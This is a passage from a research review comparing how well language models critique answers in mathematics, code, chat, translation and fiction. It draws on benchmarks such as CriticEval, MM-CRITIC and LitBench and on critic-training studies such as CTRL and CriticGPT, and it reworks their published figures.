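| Code without results | 2.77 | 10.37 | 10.33 | 24.38 |
| **Average of these four** | 3.19 | 18.53 | 11.36 | 23.06 |

Models score higher on each of the five language and alignment tasks than on any mathematics or code task, both in written critiques and in pairwise accuracy. The gap in written critiques also holds for each of the 35 models individually. Their results average 5.53 for language and alignment and 3.30 for mathematics and code, so the published averages of 4.92 and 3.19 probably come from a different selection of models, but the gap is large either way. It is smallest for GPT-4 (8.09 against 7.53) and largest for Llama-2-70B (5.63 against 2.24).

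The correlations show a less clear difference. They averaged 25.2 for the two mathematics tasks and 27.3 for the language and alignment tasks, and models were more accurate at scoring programs written to solve mathematics problems than at scoring chat. The correlation for code was only 11.9, which lowers the average. So the models could rank mathematics answers about as well as chat answers, but wrote much worse critiques of them. Perhaps they could tell that a solution seemed wrong without being able to locate the mistake.

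Pairwise accuracy looks very poor in mathematics and code, which may be partly due to the answers the prompt allows. In the published example of the prompt, the critic can also answer that neither response is significantly better, which always counts as wrong. A critic that guessed at random among the three options would be right in both orders one time in nine, or 11%, which is roughly what the models scored. If both programs in a pair fail, a critic may answer "neither" even if people thought one of them came closer to working.

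### Why meta-feedback reverses the order

In the meta-feedback test, a model scores another model's critique, and the benchmark compares the model's scores with those of three human experts. The average correlation is 3.12 on the language and alignment tasks, which is barely better than scoring critiques at random, and 23.06 on mathematics and code, which is still weak.

Both results can hold because the model giving meta-feedback sees the reference critique. Suppose that, according to the reference, a solution drops a minus sign in its third line, but the critique places the error in the fifth. A model can tell that the critique is wrong by comparing the two sentences, without solving the problem. The hard part of critiquing mathematics is finding the flaw, and the reference already identifies it. Reference solutions similarly let inexpensive models keep up with frontier ones in proof grading.

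A reference helps less with a chat answer, because the answer can have several real faults and a good critique may pick different ones. It can also be unclear how good a critique is. In one CriticEval example, a user asked how to detail a car (clean it thoroughly), and GPT-3.5 told the user to remove the fuel tank, take out the interior and dismantle the engine. The critique praised this as a detailed guide and suggested adding a reminder to wash the car first. Three experts gave the critique 6, 5 and 4, and the answer had a human-checked mark of 5 out of 7. A model that called the critique useless would have had good reason to, but would have been marked down for disagreeing with the experts.

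A simpler cause may also be that critiques of chat vary less in quality, which would lower any correlation. Critiques of mathematics can be exactly right or completely wrong, whereas many critiques of chat are probably somewhere in between. Lan and colleagues found that models did worse at meta-feedback without the references, but they don't split that result by domain, so nobody has tested directly whether the references give mathematics and code their advantage.

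### Revising an answer with the model's own critique

The researchers also had models revise answers using a reference critique, their own critique, or no critique. They call the model's own critique "self-feedback", but the answers came from a fixed pool written by other models, so the result provides little evidence about whether models can see flaws in their own work.

On the language and alignment tasks, revisions scored 5.16 out of 10 with no critique and 5.48 with the model's own critique. On mathematics and code, 14.44% of revised answers were right with no critique and 13.01% with the model's own critique. Both differences are small, but they go in opposite directions, which fits the rest of the benchmark. A translation may still be decent after a misplaced suggestion, but following a critique that blames the wrong step in a calculation can add a new error and leave the old one in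 place.

With the reference critiques, the results rose to 7.12 on the language and alignment tasks and 43.66% on mathematics and code. InternLM2-20B, for example, got 10.33% of the mathematics and code answers right using its own critiques and 50.50% using the references. A better critic might not produce gains this large, because GPT-4 had seen the correct answers when it drafted the references. Annotators removed direct mentions of the correct solution, but a critique that names the exact error and suggests a repair still gives the reviser much of the solution, and a critic working without the answer may not be able to write such a critique.

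### Flaws in good answers

Models critiqued poor answers best, with an average score of 5.14, compared with 4.76 for middling answers and 4.66 for good ones. To find out why, Lan and colleagues had annotators sort the errors into three types. Obvious errors, such as a misused word in a translation, are easy to spot and fix. Complex errors, such as faulty reasoning, are hard to fix. Subtle errors, such as a slight misunderstanding of the context, are hard to spot but often easy to fix.

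| Answers | Obvious errors | Complex errors | Subtle errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 75% | 16% | 9% |
| Middling | 29% | 46% | 25% |
| Good | 20% | 32% | 48% |

Critics probably missed more errors in good answers because nearly half of those errors were subtle. Models also did worse at comparing answers that were closer in quality. They picked the better answer in 39.73% of pairs with a good and a poor answer, and in 29.80% of pairs with a good and a middling one.

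The correlations don't show this decline. They were 21.93 for poor answers, 23.10 for middling ones and 20.62 for good ones. Lan and colleagues explain that people gave many poor answers a mark near 1, while models gave them higher marks.

Fully correct answers are a special case because the right critique is mostly praise. GPT-4's average score fell from 7.86 on good answers to 6.07 on correct ones, and the average for Auto-J-13B, a model trained as a critic, fell from 4.24 to 3.10. But GPT-3.5 rose from 4.63 to 6.04, and most of the other models also scored higher on correct answers than on good ones. GPT-4 and Auto-J may have looked for faults that weren't there. A high score on correct answers isn't necessarily a sign of skill, because a weaker critic that tends to approve of everything would do well without examining them.

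Answer quality shifts the written scores by about half a point, while the two groups of tasks differ by 1.73 points, so somewhat better answers in mathematics and code couldn't account for the whole gap. The answers could still differ in ways the quality marks don't capture. "Good" means something different for a proof attempt than for a pizza recipe, and the marks don't measure whether flaws are equally hard to find in both.

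### Is it the subject or the difficulty?

The mathematics and code questions may have been harder than the others, because Lan and colleagues kept only those that some models with 70 billion parameters had answered wrongly. They wanted answers with a variety of flaws, and most models could solve the easy questions. They describe no such filter for the other tasks. Of the 35 critics, 25 were open models with about 70 billion parameters or fewer, so many were probably critiquing answers to questions they couldn't have answered themselves.

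The standard of comparison also differs. GPT-4 drafted the reference critiques for all nine tasks, but it saw the correct answers only for mathematics and code, where it had struggled without them. Critiques in those two domains are therefore compared with references drafted with more information than those for the other tasks. People revised the drafts where they thought necessary, changing about a quarter of the critiques of single answers across the benchmark.

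Lan and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's drafts inevitably influenced the annotators on more open-ended tasks such as chat. This favours critiques that make the same points as GPT-4's, and GPT-4 is also the grader. On the language and alignment tasks, GPT-4's own critiques averaged 8.09, slightly above the 8 assigned to the reference critiques, and GLM-4's averaged 8.15. Critiques that people wrote from scratch averaged 5.61 across all the tasks, with fewer mistakes than GPT-4's but more omissions. GPT-4's marks agreed fairly well with human marks when the researchers checked them, but a grader can agree with people overall and still be more lenient in one domain.

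Correlations and pairwise accuracy avoid part of this problem because they don't rely on GPT-4 to grade the critic, although GPT-4 did propose the marks that people then adjusted. The gap for code remains on both measures, but the gap for mathematics nearly disappears on correlations. If the subject itself made critique harder, the scores for mathematics should have been lower than they were.

At least one of the other five tasks, question answering, isn't really open-ended, because its items come from commonsense datasets with known answers. It got the best written critiques of the nine tasks. Removing it barely changes the averages, which become 4.85 for written critiques, 26.4 for correlations and 26.8% for pairwise accuracy. The task also allows a rough comparison with CriticBench, where GPT-4's F1 was about 20 points higher on mathematics than on commonsense questions. In CriticEval,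 GPT-4 averaged 8.24 on question answering and 7.76 on mathematics in words. The two benchmarks rank fairly similar pairs of subjects in opposite orders, apparently because they measure different parts of a critique and their questions were selected differently.

### Newer critics

All of these models date from early 2024 or before, and open models improved quickly as critics. In *Training Language Models to Critique With Multi-agent Feedback*, Lan, Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested newer models later that year, apparently on CriticEval's development set, since their GPT-4 figures match the earlier ones for that set. Qwen2-72B averaged 7.83 for written critiques, close to GPT-4's 7.90 and well above the 5.18 of its predecessor, Qwen-72B. Llama-3-70B averaged 7.05. These averages cover all nine tasks, so they don't show directly whether the domain gap remained. But 7.83 is so close to the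 reference score of 8 that Qwen2-72B can't have had a large gap unless its critiques of the language and alignment tasks scored well above the references.

The same work partly breaks down the scores of a trained critic with 7 billion parameters. Four models listed the flaws in each training answer, GPT-4 discarded the inaccurate points and merged the rest, and the critic learned to imitate the resulting critiques. It then averaged 5.03 on mathematics and code, and its overall average implies about 6.25 on the other tasks. Reinforcement learning that rewarded critiques with fewer mistakes raised these averages to 5.53 and about 6.50. The remaining gap of about 1 point is about half the 2.1-point gap of InternLM2-7B-Chat, a model of the same size, on the development set.

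Many newer models also reason at length before answering, which helped greatly with hard mathematics on ProcessBench but may not help with judging long pieces of writing. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026), the open model Qwen3-32B had an average rank correlation of 0.56 with a rubric and no thinking, and 0.45 in what appears to be the same test with thinking switched on. GPT-5.2 averaged only 0.24 with a rubric, but its results ranged from −0.34 to 0.56 depending on what it was judging, which makes the average hard to interpret. The comparison also doesn't include mathematics. Still, these results don't suggest that open-ended answers have become easy to judge. If reasoning has mainly improved critiques of mathematics and code, the order that CriticEval found could well have reversed by now.

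### The same plan with images

*MM-CRITIC* (Zeng, Luo and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a repeat of CriticEval. It tested how well 18 models critique answers to questions that involve images. Twelve models, most of them small, wrote the 4,471 answers, which cover tasks in eight categories, including mathematics, coding, perception and planning. GPT-4o marked the answers and wrote the reference critiques. GPT-4.1 graded the 18 models' critiques from 0 to 10, with the reference again counting as an 8.

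The comparison between domains is fairer here than in CriticEval. Zeng and colleagues picked questions at random from each of more than 500 tasks, without choosing harder ones for mathematics and code. GPT-4o also had a correct or reference answer in every category, so critics faced a similar standard across domains.

The following figures are averages of the published results over the 18 models. One coding score appears in the paper as 80.84, presumably a misprint for 8.084.

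| Answers | Written critique | Accuracy of verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 6.64 | 79% |
| Coding | 6.73 | 78% |
| Perception | 6.74 | 77% |
| Knowledge | 6.63 | 76% |
| All questions with one correct answer | 6.71 | 79% |
| All open-ended questions | 6.94 | 77% |

CriticEval's pattern does not appear here. Critiques of mathematics and coding are about as good as critiques of perception and knowledge. However, the figures for all four subjects come from questions with one correct answer, so they don't measure how well models critique open-ended answers. The last two rows are a better test. Written critiques were better on open-ended questions by an average of only 0.23 points, and 12 of the 18 models showed this difference. Verdicts were slightly less accurate on open-ended questions, where an answer counted as correct if GPT-4o judged it consistent with a reference answer.

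Mathematics did come last when nine of the models corrected weak answers. Corrections averaged 4.95 in mathematics, 5.53 in coding and between 5.63 and 6.26 in the other categories, with only 35 answers in each category. The models received no critique. They were told only that the answer wasn't good enough and asked for a better one, so these scores mostly measure how well models answer the questions.

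Answer quality also had a slightly different effect in MM-CRITIC, where middling answers got the worst critiques and critiques of good answers scored highly. This may not contradict CriticEval, because the good answers in MM-CRITIC include fully correct ones, which CriticEval counts separately and which most of its models found easier to critique. The nine models again had difficulty choosing between a middling and a good answer. They were right in 59% of those pairs, compared with 84% for pairs of a poor and a middling answer, and 50% for guessing.

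The similar scores across subjects may hide real differences. GPT-4.1 tended to give longer critiques higher marks, and no model whose critiques averaged under 1,000 in length scored above 8. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, which wrote at length, beat the larger Qwen2.5-VL-72B by 8.22 to 6.91. If the marks partly reflect length, and a model writes about as much on every subject, its scores will vary less between subjects than the quality of its critiques does. Images could have a similar effect, since a model that misreads a diagram will go wrong in any subject.

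MM-CRITIC also used stronger critics than CriticEval, so its results can't show which change removed the gap. But in CriticEval, GPT-4 was the best critic overall and had the smallest gap, even with the harder mathematics and code questions. The most likely explanation is that CriticEval's mathematics and code problems were too hard for the weaker models, while its other problems were more manageable. A simple test would be to run current models on CriticEval and publish the results for each task.

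## The view that critique is a general skill that transfers

The benchmarks disagree about which subjects models critique best, but a model that critiques one subject well may still critique the others well. People who see critique as a general skill think much of it has little to do with the subject. Whether the answer is an essay or a program, a critic has to doubt it, check it against the question and explain what is wrong. Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *CRITIQUE-CODER* that practice at critiquing code improves a model's critique and reasoning across a broad range of tasks. In *Critique Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Yue and Chen (2025) compare such practice to how people learn by analysing answers instead of copying them.

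Models do seem to approve answers without checking them in more than one subject. *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2025) calls this rubber-stamping and reports it in critiques of mathematics by Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. The CriticEval critique that praised a guide to cleaning a car, although the guide said to remove the fuel tank, looks like the same mistake. If practice on mathematics teaches a model to check answers before approving them, its critiques of practical advice like this might improve too.

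But a critic also needs relevant knowledge. Lan and colleagues give an example from CriticEval in which Qwen-72B-Chat compared two Chinese translations of a sentence about the composer Darius Milhaud, who wrote a suite for clarinet, violin and piano. The first translation turned the clarinet into a flute, and the second turned it into a trombone and the suite into a quartet. The model objected to the second version's description of the piece but missed the flute in the first, which it preferred. It presumably knows the Chinese word for a flute, so checking more carefully might have been enough to catch that error, but care wouldn't help a critic that didn't know the word.

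How well critique transfers therefore depends largely on how many of a critic's mistakes come from careless checking rather than missing knowledge. Training on programs could plausibly reduce careless checking in every domain, but it can't supply knowledge the model lacks, such as how to read Chinese.

### Correlation across models

If critique is a general skill, the models that write good critiques of mathematics and code should also write good critiques of chat, summaries and translations. Lan and colleagues published scores for all 35 of their models on every task, so this is easy to test. The test ranks the models by their average score for written critiques, first on the five language and alignment tasks and then on the four mathematics and code tasks. For each model, d is the difference between its two ranks, and tied models each get the average of the ranks they occupy.

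| Model | Language and alignment | Place | Mathematics and code | Place | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4 | 8.15 | 1 | 6.67 | 2 | 1 |
| GPT-4 | 8.09 | 2 | 7.53 | 1 | 1 |
| Qwen-Max | 7.62 | 3 | 5.44 | 3 | 0 |
| Baichuan2 Turbo | 7.01 | 5 | 3.70 | 12 | 49 |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.90 | 15 | 4.34 | 8 | 49 |
| Llama-2-70B | 5.63 | 17 | 2.24 | 25 | 64 |
| Vicuna-33B | 5.19 | 18 | 2.10 | 26 | 64 |
| Yi-34B | 4.03 | 32 | 3.02 | 19 | 169 |
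| InternLM-20B | 2.75 | 35 | 1.31 | 35 | 0 |
| Other 26 models | | | | | 273.5 |
| All 35 models | | | | | 670.5 |

The Spearman correlation is then

ρ = 1 − (6 × 670.5) ÷ (35 × (35² − 1)) = 1 − 4,023 ÷ 42,840 = 0.91

This is a strong correlation. Someone who needed a critic for chat and had only the mathematics and code scores would have picked GPT-4, which ranked second on the language and alignment tasks and scored almost as high as the best model. The scores are less useful for choosing between similar models. Among the 15 models that ranked 11th to 25th on the language and alignment tasks, the correlation falls to 0.68.

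General capability could explain the correlation without a separate critique skill, since stronger models tend to be better at most things. Lan and colleagues found that critique improved steadily with the number of parameters and concluded that it is closely tied to a model's overall capability. The improvement was not always even across tasks. From the smallest to the largest Llama-2 model, scores rose by 1.02 on the language and alignment tasks but by only 0.26 on mathematics and code. From Qwen-7B to Qwen-72B, they rose by 1.34 on the language and alignment tasks and by 1.74 on mathematics and code.

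The correlation is 0.95 among the ten models with 6 or 7 billion parameters, so size can't be the whole explanation. But models of the same size can differ greatly in how well their developers trained them. InternLM-7B came last of the ten on the language and alignment tasks and eighth on mathematics and code, while its successor, InternLM2-7B, came first on both. The newer model is probably better at most things.

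CriticEval's correction scores can help separate critique from general capability. The main ones measure how well models revise an answer when given a reference critique, so the models don't have to find the flaw themselves. If critique were a distinct skill, correction scores on mathematics and code should be much worse than critique scores on the same tasks at predicting how well a model critiques chat and summaries.

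Across the 13 models in the main results, scores for critiquing the language and alignment tasks correlate more strongly with scores for critiquing mathematics and code (0.91) than with scores for correcting mathematics and code (0.74). Much of the difference is due to GPT-3.5, which was second best at correction but ninth at critiquing the language and alignment tasks. Without it, the correlations are 0.96 and 0.89. Critiques in different domains may share something beyond general capability, but with so few models the evidence is weak.

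GPT-4 both drafted the references and did the grading. This could also raise the correlation, because a model that writes like GPT-4 could do well on both groups of tasks regardless of its skill at finding flaws.

Two of the 35 models, Auto-J-13B and UltraCM-13B, give an early hint of what training as a critic does. Both were trained from Llama-2-13B on critiques written by GPT-4. The table compares their written critiques with those of the ordinary chat version of Llama-2-13B.

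| Task | Llama-2-13B-Chat | Auto-J-13B | UltraCM-13B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | 4.52 | 3.58 | 2.43 |
| Chat | 4.26 | 5.75 | 5.82 |
| Question answering | 5.44 | 5.26 | 5.56 |
| Summarising | 4.36 | 5.59 | 6.36 |
| Harmlessness | 6.50 | 4.96 | 4.22 |
| Mathematics and code, average | 2.06 | 3.18 | 3.17 |

Both critics did better than the chat model on chat, summaries, and mathematics and code, but worse on translation and harmlessness. If critique were a single skill, we would expect training to raise all of these scores. The comparison isn't exact, because the chat model was also trained in conversation and safety, which may explain its high score on harmlessness. Still, nothing in the correlation across models suggests that critic training could have such uneven effects.

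### Training critics on code and mathematics

Training experiments test transfer more directly. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic called CTRL on 18,820 competitive programming problems, starting from Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight coding model with 32 billion parameters.

In the first stage, the model saw what happened when a program ran against its tests, and used that information to write a critique. It then learned to write the same critique from the problem and the program alone. In the second stage, it wrote several critiques of each program, and a fixed copy of the original model revised the program after reading each one. A critique earned a reward of 1 if the revised program passed every test and 0 if it didn't. The training compares each critique with the others in its group:

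advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of eight critiques lead to a working program, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. The two successful critiques then get an advantage of 1.73 and the other six get −0.58, so the model becomes more likely to write critiques like the successful ones. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that program.

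Xie and colleagues then tested the critic on JudgeBench, a benchmark that includes 350 pairs of answers by GPT-4o to questions on general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Only one answer in each pair is right, and the critic has to choose it. CTRL chose correctly 64.3% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This was comparable to the accuracy of stronger models such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and CTRL did particularly well on the coding questions. Xie and colleagues conclude that its ability to tell right answers from wrong ones generalises beyond code.

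The 64.3% doesn't by itself establish that critique skill transfers, because it includes the coding questions, where CTRL was strongest. Qwen2.5-Coder could presumably also choose the right answer fairly often before it was trained as a critic, so a comparison with Claude doesn't show how much the training added. The gain over Qwen2.5-Coder on the questions that don't involve code would measure transfer.

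Tang and colleagues did compare SCRIT, the critic they trained to stop Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct from rubber-stamping solutions, with the untrained model. As in CTRL's first stage, the model had help only while writing its training examples. It studied a correct solution to a mathematics problem, then critiqued another solution to the same problem step by step and corrected it. The model then checked its own corrections, and Tang and colleagues kept only the critiques whose corrections passed. They trained the model on 170,000 of these examples, leaving out the correct solutions it had studied.

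The table shows accuracy after correction on a mix of right and wrong solutions. ARC-C contains school science questions, GPQA contains very hard science questions, and MMLU-STEM draws on exams in science, technology, engineering and mathematics. A separate version of SCRIT was trained on 10,000 science examples.

| Test | Before training | Trained on mathematics | Trained on science |
|---|---|---|---|
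| Mathematics, average of five tests | 60.6 | 62.5 | 61.8 |
| Science, average of three tests | 52.8 | 61.4 | 67.4 |
| ARC-C | 85.2 | 90.1 | |
| GPQA | 31.1 | 29.5 | |
| MMLU-STEM | 42.1 | 64.7 | |

In the first row, the mathematics figures for the untrained and mathematics-trained models are averages of the published results for each test. The paper's summary gives 60.2 and 64.5, but 64.5 is inconsistent with the paper's overall average.

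Training on mathematics raised the average science score by 8.6 points, but nearly all of the gain came from MMLU-STEM. The score on ARC-C rose by 4.9 points, and the score on GPQA fell slightly. Because MMLU-STEM includes mathematics questions, some of the gain may not be transfer.

Oddly, training on mathematics helped more with science than with mathematics. This may be because the training changed how the model handles multiple-choice questions or made it less likely to change a right answer to a wrong one. If half the solutions were right, a model that returned every solution unchanged would score about 50%, but the untrained model scored only 42.1% on MMLU-STEM. Preserving more right answers can't explain the whole gain, though, because the share of deliberately wrong MMLU-STEM solutions that the model corrected also rose, from 27.4% to 50.7%.

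The version trained on science did even better on the science tests, although it was trained on 10,000 examples instead of 170,000. Training in one subject seems to help with a neighbouring one, but it helps much less per example than training in the subject itself.

In *Critique-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) report a similar pattern for a critic based on the smaller Qwen2.5-7B. Performance improved by 9.02% on the kinds of task the critic had trained on and by 5.70% on other tasks. They checked whether the critic's verdicts were correct and whether another model's revisions reached the right answer, both of which require an answer key.

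Early experiments by Xi and colleagues on school arithmetic also cast doubt on whether critique is a single skill even within one subject. When they rewarded a critic only for the results of revision, it became better at recognising either right answers or wrong ones, and worse at recognising the other. They fixed this by training the critic's verdicts first and then rewarding verdicts and revisions together. CTRL shows a milder version of the same trade-off. Its second stage raised the F1 for recognising failed programs from 41.26 to 45.02 but lowered the F1 for recognising working ones from 95.54 to 93.19.

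### Better critics or better problem-solvers

In some experiments, critique training made models better at answering questions in other domains. Ruan and colleagues created Critique-Coder by training Qwen3-4B, a small reasoning model, on programming problems. For 80% of the problems, the model wrote a program, and its reward was the share of tests the program passed. For the other 20%, it critiqued a program it had not written and received a reward of 1 if its verdict was correct. As a control, they trained another copy of Qwen3-4B on the same problems without critique.

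They then gave all three models logic questions from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Task | Qwen3-4B | Trained to write code | Critique-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating with dates and times | 40.5 | 45.0 | 48.5 |
| Working out what a pronoun refers to | 43.3 | 43.3 | 47.5 |
| Zebra puzzles | 36.5 | 40.5 | 44.0 |
| Reasoning from the rules of a board game | 66.5 | 66.5 | 71.0 |
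| Average | 46.7 | 48.8 | 52.8 |

The control makes this more convincing than a comparison before and after training. The control, ordinary training on code, added 2.1 points, and replacing a fifth of that training with critique added another 4.0. The gain on pronouns is notable because that task is about language, and ordinary training on code didn't help with it.

But these scores are for the models' own answers. Critique-Coder was not tested on finding the mistake in someone else's solution to a zebra puzzle. Even in programming, its critiques brought no improvement when Ruan and colleagues had it write ten programs for each problem in a coding benchmark, critique each program 64 times and choose the one it approved most often. They suggest that critique training makes a model reason more carefully before it answers, but that the model can't reliably judge a finished program without the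 reasoning that produced it.

If so, the experiment shows transfer of reasoning more than of critique. Critique practice also helped only when it was mixed with other training. When all of the training was critique, the model's average score across coding benchmarks fell slightly, from 44.8 to 44.5. With the 80–20 mixture, it rose to 47.2.

Critique Fine-Tuning reports a result closer to open-ended tasks. Wang and colleagues took 50,000 questions and answers from educational websites, had GPT-4o critique the answers, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B to reproduce the critiques. On MT-Bench, where a language model gives the answers in a conversation a score out of 10, the model scored 4.79 before the training and 6.49 after it. Alibaba's official instruction-following version of the same model, trained on about 2.5 million examples, scored 5.49.

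A model trained on GPT-4o's answers to the same questions, instead of its critiques, scored only 5.38, so the improvement can't come just from training on GPT-4o's prose. Something about learning from critiques seems to have made the model better at conversation.

It is harder to say that a skill moved from mathematics to chat, because only about 65% of the training questions were mathematical. The others covered business, physics, chemistry and the humanities, so the model also practised directly outside mathematics. Training on critiques also raised the strict score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions that a program can check, from 0.266 to 0.335. But the official version scored 0.333, so the critique-trained model's clear lead over it on MT-Bench nearly disappears on IFEval. Perhaps the critiques also taught the model to explain itself in a way that the MT-Bench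 judge scores highly.

MT-Bench also measures only how well the model writes its own answers. A model could learn from critiques to write fuller, more careful replies without getting better at finding faults in another model's reply.

### Checking answers outside code

Of these training studies, only the CriticGPT work tested critiques outside verifiable tasks. McAleese and colleagues focused on code, but they wanted a method that would also work for long, open-ended answers that a test suite can't check.

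CriticGPT and the version of ChatGPT it was compared with started from the same GPT-4 checkpoint. Contractors rated several model-written critiques of each program for accuracy, completeness and general helpfulness. They had planted a flaw in most of the programs, so they knew of a specific problem to look for in the critiques. A reward model learned to predict their ratings, and CriticGPT then learned to write critiques that the reward model scored highly. Almost all of the programs were short pieces of Python from conversations with ChatGPT.

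In one example, ChatGPT wrote a function that was supposed to open files only inside a directory called "/safedir". The function checked whether a file's full path began with those characters. CriticGPT quoted the check and pointed out that someone could get around it with a similarly named directory. A path beginning "/safedir_private", for instance, would pass. Quoting a passage and explaining what is wrong with it works just as well for an essay, but this objection depends on knowing how file paths work.

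The training added to the model's general capability, at least for code. McAleese and colleagues estimate that, without the training, ChatGPT would need around 30 times as much pre-training compute to match CriticGPT at finding planted bugs.

In the test outside code, CriticGPT reviewed ChatGPT training answers that a human rater had called flawless. Most of these answers weren't code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another reviewer read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. In a separate check without critiques, a second rater gave a similarly poor rating to only 6% of answers that the first had called flawless.

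The 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT flagged, while the 6% comes from a second rating of "flawless" answers without that selection. Suppose CriticGPT flags 200 out of 1,000 "flawless" answers. Reviewers would confirm a serious problem in 48 of those 200, or 4.8% of all 1,000 answers. In a random sample of 200, second raters would object to about 12.

The fourfold difference could have several causes. CriticGPT may have been good at picking out bad answers, and its critiques may have helped reviewers see real flaws they had missed. Both would be signs of skill, but a confident critique may also have persuaded some reviewers to mark down a good answer. Showing the flagged answers to other raters without the critiques would help to measure how well CriticGPT picked out bad answers. To measure how easily critiques mislead reviewers, researchers could attach convincing but false critiques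 to good answers and see how often reviewers accepted them.

In the other 76% of cases, reviewers didn't confirm a serious problem. Some of those critiques probably raised real but minor points, and others reported invented flaws. A company checking its training data might be happy to read four critiques to find one bad answer, but someone who wants help with an essay probably wouldn't.

The audit's overall rate of 24% also combines code with everything else, so the rate outside code could be much lower. To take invented shares, if 30% of the flagged answers were code and reviewers confirmed 60% of those, code would contribute 18 of the 24 percentage points. The rate for the remaining answers would then be only about 9%, not far above the 6% that second raters found without help. "Not code" is also a broad category that presumably includes mathematics and factual questions, which have answers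 that people can check, as well as advice and stories, which often don't.

Another result supports the view that critique is a general skill. The reward model also scored CriticGPT's critiques of these answers, and reviewers found more real problems and fewer invented ones when they started with the highest-scoring critiques. Its scores were evidently a useful guide to the quality of critiques even when the answers were mostly not code. But the reward model was trained on as much of ChatGPT's ordinary rating data as the computing budget allowed, as well as on ratings of code critiques. CriticGPT was trained to score highly on this reward model, so its success outside code may come partly from those ordinary ratings and not only from training on code.

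## The view that critique skill is specific to its domain

CriticGPT found flaws in answers outside code, but it was trained partly on ratings of such answers. People who think critique skill is specific to its domain would say it needed that training. On this view, a useful critique depends on knowing the subject and what its readers value, and practice on programs teaches neither. Checking step by step works well on a proof but is of little use for a story, where readers may like an ending because it doesn't follow from what came before.

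For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) read 50 pairs of stories from a writing forum to see why one story in each pair was more popular. One winner was about a tyrannical queen who wins over her opponents with absurd politeness, while one of the losers was a science-fiction tale with too many characters and a rapidly shifting point of view. Some losing stories had grammatical errors or were incoherent, but most lost for other reasons. A critic could therefore find every error in both stories in a pair and still not know which one readers preferred.

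If the view is right, models that critique mathematics well should judge fiction poorly until they are trained on fiction. When they review research, they should also miss the flaws that only a specialist would notice.

### Stories that Reddit users voted on

Users of r/WritingPrompts, a forum on Reddit, post short stories in response to prompts and vote for the ones they like. Fein and colleagues paired stories written for the same prompt and counted the one with more votes as better. Their test set has 2,480 pairs from 2023 or later, and their training set has 43,827 older pairs. Votes depend on more than quality, so they kept only stories with at least ten votes, and only pairs in which the winner was posted later but was still clearly ahead. The longer story won 65% of the remaining pairs, so the researchers removed pairs until length no longer predicted the winner.

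Judges with no training on these votes read both stories, wrote an explanation and picked one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best at 73.1%, GPT-4.1 got 70.2%, and Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, got 58.1%.

Fein and colleagues then trained small models on the older pairs. One kind, a Bradley–Terry reward model, gives each story a score r and turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

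probability that A wins = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A lead of one point means a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points means 88%. Training adjusts the scores so that the actual winners get higher probabilities. The best of these models, built on a Llama with 8 billion parameters, picked the winner 78% of the time, about 20 percentage points better than the off-the-shelf Llama of the same size and 5 percentage points better than Claude.

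Training on fiction evidently taught these judges something that general training hadn't. General ability still helped, since the larger off-the-shelf models beat the smaller ones. But reasoning skill added little, although it makes a big difference to critiques of hard mathematics. DeepSeek-R1, which has the same base model as DeepSeek-V3 but much more reasoning training, scored 71.0% against V3's 70.0%, a gap that could easily be chance. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini also scored 70.0%, about the same as GPT-4.1.

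Writing out the reasoning even seemed to lower accuracy. A reward model that answered only "A" or "B" matched the best Bradley–Terry model at 78%, but a version that first wrote an analysis got 72%. Fein and colleagues conclude that sequential reasoning adds noise when a model judges a narrative. Another possible cause is that the model learned its chain-of-thought reasoning by imitating GPT-4.1, whose own verdicts were right only 70.2% of the time. Larger versions of the reasoning judge did better, reaching 74%, so reasoning may hurt small models more than large ones.

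The trained judges may have learned what Reddit users vote for more than what makes a story good. To test this, the researchers had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 new stories for each of 40 prompts, and used their best model to choose the best and worst story for each prompt. Crowd workers preferred the story it ranked first 57% of the time and the one it ranked last 41% of the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance. Some of the trained model's skill carried over to new writers and readers, but much of it apparently didn't, even when the stories compared were the ones it ranked highest and lowest. Critique skill could therefore be specific to something as narrow as one forum's taste in fiction.

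### When neither piece contains an error

WritingPreferenceBench, the benchmark in *Beyond Correctness* (2025), tests whether models can pick the better of two pieces of writing without relying on errors. Twenty language models wrote the pieces, which range from poetry to advertising copy, and a filter discarded those with factual mistakes, serious grammatical errors or clear departures from the prompt. The benchmark has 1,200 English and 600 Chinese pairs, matched for length. Professional evaluators scored each piece from 0 to 3. According to *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, which reuses 263 of the pairs, the evaluators considered creativity, style and emotional resonance. The benchmark includes only pairs for which at least two of three evaluators agreed on the better piece.

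| Kind of judge | Models | Average accuracy | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models that only give a score | 4 | 52.7% | 62.6% |
| General language models | 14 | 53.9% | 68.7% |
| Reward models that write out their reasoning | 3 | 64.6% | 81.8% |

The paper's headline figure for the third group, 81.8%, is one model's result in English, while 64.6% is the average of all three models' published results in both languages. Two of the score-only models have the same English average and identical English results in seven of the eight genres, presumably because of a copying error. Leaving out one of these two sets of English results raises the score-only group's average to 53.5%.

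*Beyond Correctness* contrasts the score-only models' near-chance results with the 95% that reward models reach on RewardBench, a test of safety, factual accuracy and instruction-following. The gap suggests that being good at spotting errors doesn't make a model good at judging style. But two answers without errors would be hard to compare in any domain. A good mathematics critic, for example, might struggle to say which of two correct proofs is more elegant.

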